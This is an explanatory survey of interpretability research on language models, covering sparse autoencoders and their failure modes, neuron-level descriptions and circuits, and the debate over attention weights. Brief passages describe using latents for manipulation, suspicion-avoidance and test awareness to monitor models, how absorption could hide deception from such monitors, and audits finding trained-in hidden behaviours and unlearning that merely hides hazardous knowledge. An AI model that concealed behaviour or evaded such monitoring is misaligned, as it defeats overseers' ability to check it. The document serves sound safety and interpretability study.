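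They then compared latents with neurons in a blinded test, in which an annotator scored how well a single explanation fitted each one. The examples came from the whole range of activations, because top-activating examples alone can mislead. The median score was 12 for latents, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The annotator was one of the researchers, and the test covered only 162 latents and neurons, but an automated comparison also favoured latents. Claude read a description of a latent or neuron and judged whether it promoted a given word. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

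### What a reconstruction leaves out

To see how much an SAE misses, researchers replace the real activations with x̂ and let the network continue. They usually report the result as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "with zeros" means that they set the activations to zero instead. The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%.

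These percentages are less impressive than they look when the SAE replaces the residual stream, because setting the whole stream to zero damages the network so badly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread started by an interpretability researcher, one participant gives the example of a model whose loss is originally 2, rises to 3 with the SAE and rises to 13 with the stream set to zero. The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, yet a language model whose loss goes from 2 to 3 has become much less capable.

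Gao and colleagues therefore converted the loss into an equivalent amount of training compute. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. But GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most SAEs were at 1% to 10%, or lower. A single SAE caused this drop, and tracing a circuit through several layers requires one at each layer. Another participant thought SAEs could still be useful and proposed judging them by the tasks they help with.

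### Splitting and absorption

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can have several latents where a smaller one has one, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer transformer, an SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 had three, and larger ones had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

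Splitting a feature among several latents can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", and either a single latent or a pair could be the more useful description. But the method itself causes some splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an accurate SAE has to split any feature that occupies more dimensions than the number of latents the SAE may use at a time.

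A worse problem is absorption, in which a latent does not activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found a latent that is active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", although the network can spell "short". A second latent responds to "short" in all its forms, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the second latent greatly reduced the network's preference for "S" as the first letter. The ablation had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction.

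The sparsity penalty causes this gap. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE with a latent for each must activate both at strength 1 on the word "short", which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same vector by itself at strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second arrangement, in which the "starts with S" latent stays off on "short". *C²R* (2026) proves that both the penalty and the TopK rule favour splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good.

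The same pressure can merge distinct features just because they are active together. In the triangle model, features 1 and 2 together give h = (0.5, 0.87). The penalty is 2λ for using both true directions, but only λ for using a new latent that points along h. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this problem feature composition.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. This is a problem for safety monitoring because a latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate on the kind of deception for which the SAE has a more specific latent.

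### Good scores on random networks

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others rare, and about 20 were active at a time. All four types of SAE they tested reached an explained variance of about 71%, which would normally be considered reasonable, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features found were among the most common, which suggests that SAEs trained on real networks may miss most of the rare ones.

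They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the network's knowledge.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained SAEs on the trained and random versions, and had another language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. Each description's score depended on how accurately that model could use it to judge whether the latent was active on the marked words in a text. The scores for trained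 and random networks were close in many settings, especially in the larger models.

A random network has learned nothing, so good descriptions of its latents can't be evidence of learned computation. They probably come from the text. Even a random network starts from the same vector each time a token appears, and a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions' scores fell to about chance.

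The latents themselves did differ. In the random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and few of the others made sense. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something in a trained network, not that they find nothing there.

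Testing what latents do gives stronger evidence. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the weights to calculate which words each latent promotes. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". That share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but it leaves most latents without a simple description in terms of words. Some of those may instead influence which tokens attention heads attend to. To test the latents that did promote a coherent group, Liu and Deng ablated samples of them in one Gemma model and one Llama model, pairing each with a latent of similar strength that promoted no such group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the latent with the coherent group had the larger effect on the word it was predicted to promote.

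### Connections that do no useful work

Describing a network's circuits requires knowing how its features affect each other, as well as what the features are. The obvious method is to multiply the direction that one component writes by the direction that another reads. This gives a virtual weight, the strength of the direct connection between them. But all these connections pass through the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. In the triangle model, features 1 and 2 have a connection of −0.5 only because two dimensions are too few to give all three features perpendicular directions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a network's circuits in general, rather than for one prompt at a time.

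Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a real transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model can predict the final "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Yet its largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but other parts of the network usually outweigh it, so it does little damage. Both ends of the connection are tokens, whose meaning needs no interpretation, so a badly chosen set of features can't explain it. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million direct connections from input to output. Only about 2.1 million parameters determine them, so training can't set each one separately.

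The researchers described the MLP layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. They wrote out all of the network's virtual weights, about 331 million, and measured how much each one changes the output. For a sample of the weights, they also tested whether removing each one raises the loss. Large weights were often unimportant, and some important ones were small. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

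The resulting network was still not readable by a person. Almost half of the sampled weights helped at least slightly on average, which implies tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about the number of parameters in the original network, performance became much worse. They suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections, but have not found such a set.

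### What sparse autoencoders are still used for

Researchers in 2026 mostly use SAEs to generate leads rather than complete explanations. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which latents are active, such as those for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts, or trace how they contributed to the behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers also use latents to steer models, which means changing a model's behaviour by forcing a latent up or down. A note in the May edition of *Circuits Updates* reports that a latent's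 connections to later parts of the network help predict whether steering will work.

The procedure is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the residual stream over each conversation turn and train the SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged SAE's strongest was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged SAE's latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying the right turn among ten candidates (74% correct against 95%), because ordinary latents often refer to specific words in the text.

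## Describing a neuron by its effect on the output

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. That impression came mostly from looking at what activates a neuron. Several studies from 2026 instead examine what a neuron's output vector contributes to the prediction.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the network's score for "John" both on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if we consider only the topics of these questions. Its automatic description, one of those by Choi and colleagues, does not mention "John".

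### Reading an output vector

In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream, g and u are two lists of reading weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth relative of ReLU. If g · x is well below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever the other reading is. If g · x is positive, the gate is open and the activation takes the sign of u · x. With g · x = 2 and u · x = −1.5, the activation is 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64, so the neuron adds −2.64 times its output vector v. Negative activations therefore push the stream in the opposite direction from positive ones and can do a different job. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. The "John" neuron works at its negative pole, so it is −v that promotes "John".

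The logit lens is the simplest way to read such a vector. It takes the stream at some layer, skips the later layers and computes the logits directly, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. This works near the output, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that it often fails in earlier layers, where the network does not yet represent information in the form the output stage uses.

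The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each entry of a later stream changes when an entry of the earlier one changes slightly. Researchers compute it at many text positions and average the results into one matrix J for each layer. Leaving out normalisation, the two lenses are

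logit lens: scores = U v

J-lens: scores = U J v

where each row of U is one token's fixed vector. In the toy vocabulary, "Rome" has the vector (0, 1) and "Paris" has (1, 0). If an early neuron has the output vector (1, 0), the logit lens reads it as "Paris". But if the later layers on average turn a small addition of (1, 0) into (0.2, 2), the J-lens gives "Rome" a score of 2 and "Paris" 0.2. The average also covers effects on later positions, so the J-lens can pick up a contribution that prepares a word further on in the text.

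Because J is an average, the J-lens shows what a contribution tends to do across many texts, which may differ from what it does in a particular text. According to Anthropic, the average can also be noisy because the original method gives equal weight to every position, including some with very noisy gradients. The improved J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

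### Unrelated contributions

With the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron does not count as such a case, although predicting when it activates requires knowing about both the program and the Gospel. So the result supports the claim that a neuron's contribution is usually readable, but is little help in working out how many different situations produce that contribution.

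Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common reasons for avoiding neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This suggests that neurons in different layers can be related, despite the concern that networks change how they represent a concept from layer to layer. The second concern is that facts are spread over many neurons, and the tests supported it, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. The neurons they changed generally represented concepts related to the fact, however, so a researcher can still follow how the network recalls it.

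### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

This is a change of mind for Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 study that presented superposition in this network. The evidence was a circuit in which a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague, Chris Olah, had concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, since storing a feature is useful only if something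 later recovers it.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things. Instead, the small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

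These percentages depend on a person's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and people readily find patterns, as they did for random directions in BERT. Comparing the original and improved networks is more informative than either percentage alone, if both were judged by the same standard.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's responses branch out from a core during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, the explanation needs a test. Researchers can test it on copies of a network saved during training, where the response to "diy" should appear before the response to "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched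 neurons grow in this way and reports that the pattern has held in every case so far.

Preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. Counting poles also gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two poles with one job each.

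However, some apparent extra functions are measurement errors. In text that seemed unrelated, the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding words.

Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, highlights another of Cammarata's findings, that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly found copies of existing neurons. If this holds widely, training an SAE adds little. It did not hold in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where no single neuron matched the latent for Arabic script, but that model had only 512 neurons.

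### Circuits of neurons

If neurons are good units, a small number of them should explain a simple behaviour. Earlier comparisons had suggested that neuron circuits need many more parts than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues found that much of this gap arose because previous studies had used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, each of which is a sum over all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

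A better method of choosing neurons closed the rest of the gap. Ablating every neuron in turn on every prompt would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect instead:

score = (a − a′) × (change in the logit difference per unit of activation)

Here a is the neuron's activation on a phrase such as "The parents", a′ is its activation on "The parent", and the logit difference is the logit of "are" minus that of "is". If a is 1.5, a′ is 0.5 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit difference, the score is 0.4. The rate of change comes from RelP, a method that holds the network's nonlinear steps at their current values so that the rest behaves like multiplication and addition.

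They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. Some pairs were harder than the example, such as those with "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with the more distant noun. Roughly 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores, and they made a circuit about as small and faithful as those from SAEs. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that SAEs leave.

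Even so, the neurons were much easier to list than their connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, although the rule can be stated in one sentence.

They also studied questions that need two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in the way their labels suggested, but scaling the "state" group did not change it. This supports the labels, but the explanation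 leaves out the other 234 neurons.

One neuron from the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across all 50 questions. Its automatic description was about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on more than half of the questions, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

In all these tests, researchers chose the task first. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons instead. They ran ten million text prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, estimated which neurons most affected each prediction, and searched for groups of neurons that occurred together much more often than chance would explain. They then tested each group on new prompts by ablating it and, separately, by ablating the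 other neurons in the same layers. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Ablating all six on prompts ending in "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99. Ablating the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four others that matter on a large share of all prompts, gave only 0.053. Ablating any one of the six had almost no effect, so a test of single neurons would have missed the group. Other groups affect the choice between "is" and "are" after "there", close brackets or add numbers.

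Such groups explain only a minority of predictions so far. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, either the method missed the relevant group or the computation uses too many neurons for a small group to capture it.

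### How many activations a network needs

A neuron's strongest activations seem to account for most of its effect on the output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which an MLP layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%, say from 2.00 to 2.06. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

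It therefore matters less that top-activating examples leave out weaker activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide large damage to something rare, as with the bed detector. Choi and colleagues also found behaviours that depend on weaker activations.

The 92.2% depends on how the neurons are counted, as an independent test shows. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the expert that processes every token untouched. When this shared expert is included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

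The same test covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In models without mixture-of-experts layers, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models grew, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family but only 1.4-fold in Granite. Someone who wanted to follow every neuron needed for one token would therefore have more to read in a larger model.

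The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. Neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

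### Predicting a neuron from its description

To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into modes, each representing one kind of function. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". Some neurons were still polysemantic by this measure, but they had few enough modes to list.

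AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, but the passages used for comparison were random text. Random passages rarely mention any American state, so for a neuron that responds to Colorado, even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, and closer to the near misses on which Huang and colleagues found that the earlier GPT-4 descriptions failed.

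Accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose it activates in one passage out of a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron activates and wrongly pick 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its picks would be right.

The simulation test is more demanding because it measures the effect on the network. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this undid. The simulated activations undid 73% as much damage as the best possible replacement would. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.08 of that, the simulated activations would undo about 0.058. A description that only sounded right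 would not achieve this. But the test covered strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of their range.

The agents could also use a neuron's description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what the neurons respond to most, but it can't show whether they cover everything else the neurons respond to.

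### Neurons as ready-made tools

Neurons are already part of the network, so using them requires no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether this makes them useful for safety work. They chose neurons by their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most attractive as detectors when no labelled examples of the behaviour are available. Adding neurons' output vectors steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

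They also make it easy to compare two versions of a network. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, leaves each neuron in its place, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after. Shone and Dunlap used this to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

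### Objections

Before these November results appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*'s account of a report in MIT Technology Review. Tigges and colleagues have since supplied measurements for one model, which partly answers the complaint that the essay was a hunch. The 90% estimate still lacks an outside check, but inneratom-ai has announced a study in which people or models will label neurons to test it.

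Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Researchers have no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's claim and Cammarata's can both be true, because a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Even subject-verb agreement involved about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues, who mostly work at Transluce, concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

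*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. In the same article, Cammarata replies that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

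Another limit is the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one original purpose of the field was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Averages over ordinary text don't test whether interpretability can do this. People outside the leading companies also don't know whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

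Clean neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Superposition in the residual stream is plausible because in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. A neuron with one clear function could therefore still have many interference weights.

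## What attention weights explain about a prediction

Unlike neurons, attention heads move information between text positions. They do this using weights that add up to 1 and seem to show where the information came from. Researchers often display the weights as a heat map, with the darkest shading on the words that get the most weight. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues suggested that attention could also make models more interpretable.

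### Queries, keys and values

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every position it can read from. The better they match, the more of that position's value it copies. For position i, the steps are

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₗ e^score(i, l)

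output(i) = W Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

where d is the number of entries in a query and W is a matrix that turns the result into a vector the head can add to the stream. The second line is the softmax function. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would push the softmax into a range where the network learns very slowly.

Suppose a model has read "The Colosseum is", and at "is" a head's scores are 2 for "The", 1 for "Colosseum" and 0 for "is" itself. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. What each word adds also depends on its value vector:

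| Word | Weight | Length of value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Colosseum | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 |
| is | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

A heat map would highlight "The", although nearly all of the head's output comes from "Colosseum".

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, as in the last column, instead of the weight. Matching each English word in a translation to the German word it came from was also more accurate with this length than with the weight.

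### Patterns in BERT's heads

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads of a standard version of BERT. Unlike most current language models, BERT can read from later words as well as earlier ones. Some heads have simple patterns. On average, four put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next.

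Clark and colleagues looked for grammar in attention heads by treating the word each head weighted most as its prediction. They checked these predictions against newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical relations. The baseline prediction was always the word at a fixed distance, set to whatever worked best for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
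| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner and noun ("the cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and noun modifier | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for particles has the highest accuracy, 99.1%, but the head for direct objects improves far more on the baseline of guessing by distance. No single head does well on grammar as a whole. Another head links mentions of the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. It identified a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for picking the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple set of rules.

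BERT was trained without grammatical labels, so these patterns are a discovery about what its heads learned. But they don't show how much BERT's predictions depend on those patterns. The scoring also ignored two special tokens that BERT's input always contains, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives more than half of the attention.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

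Three studies in 2019 tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mostly used recurrent networks, and none used a transformer. In the recurrent networks, an attention layer near the end combines the vectors from across the text into a single vector, which is used to make the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read text in both directions. The networks classified texts, answered questions about a passage and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The first test compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the agreement between attention and sensitivity was only about 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no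 agreement and 1 means the same ranking.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They could do this for many texts in every dataset, and randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference too. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the prediction when the network had found signs of the disease, probably because the evidence was in a few specific words.

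Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors came from. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and repeated this down the ranking until the decision changed. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the decision. Ranking the vectors by gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight, often changed the decision with fewer removals. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

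Much of the difficulty in using attention weights to explain predictions comes from networks mixing information between words. After a BiLSTM has read a review, the vector at "was" can contain information about "waste", so the weight on that position doesn't necessarily measure the importance of "was". Serrano and Smith found that in networks without this mixing, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace found that agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

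Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* with experiments on BiLSTMs that sort texts into two classes. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Choosing weights this freely makes it easy to find different ones that give the same prediction. For example, if three positions push a prediction by 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third.

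Some of the tasks were also poor tests because they hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with equal attention weights on every word, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) raises the same problem and warns that conclusions from text classification may not apply to tasks such as translation.

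For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first's. This worked on all four datasets they kept, without a loss of accuracy, although the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace found. So training can produce alternative weights, but usually not the most extreme ones.

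They then tested whether the alternative weights pick out informative words. They fixed each set of weights in a simple network that processes every word separately, then trained the rest of the network. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700. The results were similar on two of the other three datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. But the result also supports the sceptics, because the second network predicted just as well with weights that were a poor guide to the text. We therefore can't use high accuracy to judge whether a network's heat map is informative.

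Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". A plausible explanation gives a reason that makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the network reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the existence of other weights does not refute a plausible explanation, but they agree that it should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants a faithful account would use attention, when other methods are designed to measure how much each input word matters.

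Results for more recent language models are mixed. *ICE* (2026) tested attention-based explanations using a score on which anything below 50% counts as misleading. In one version of the test, explanations for a Llama 3.2 model scored 86% when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, but 53% on short film reviews. Explanations for GPT-2 scored 44% on long film reviews. A good result for one model and task is therefore weak evidence about other models and tasks.

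### Attention sinks

BERT's attention to [SEP] is an early example of an attention sink, a token that gets a large share of the weight although it carries little information. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In most current language models the sink is the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker on a typical prompt.

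Attention sinks arise mainly because softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head's function. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. Of the tokens they plotted, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, the [SEP] vectors tend to be shorter where their attention weights are larger, so the two largely cancel out.

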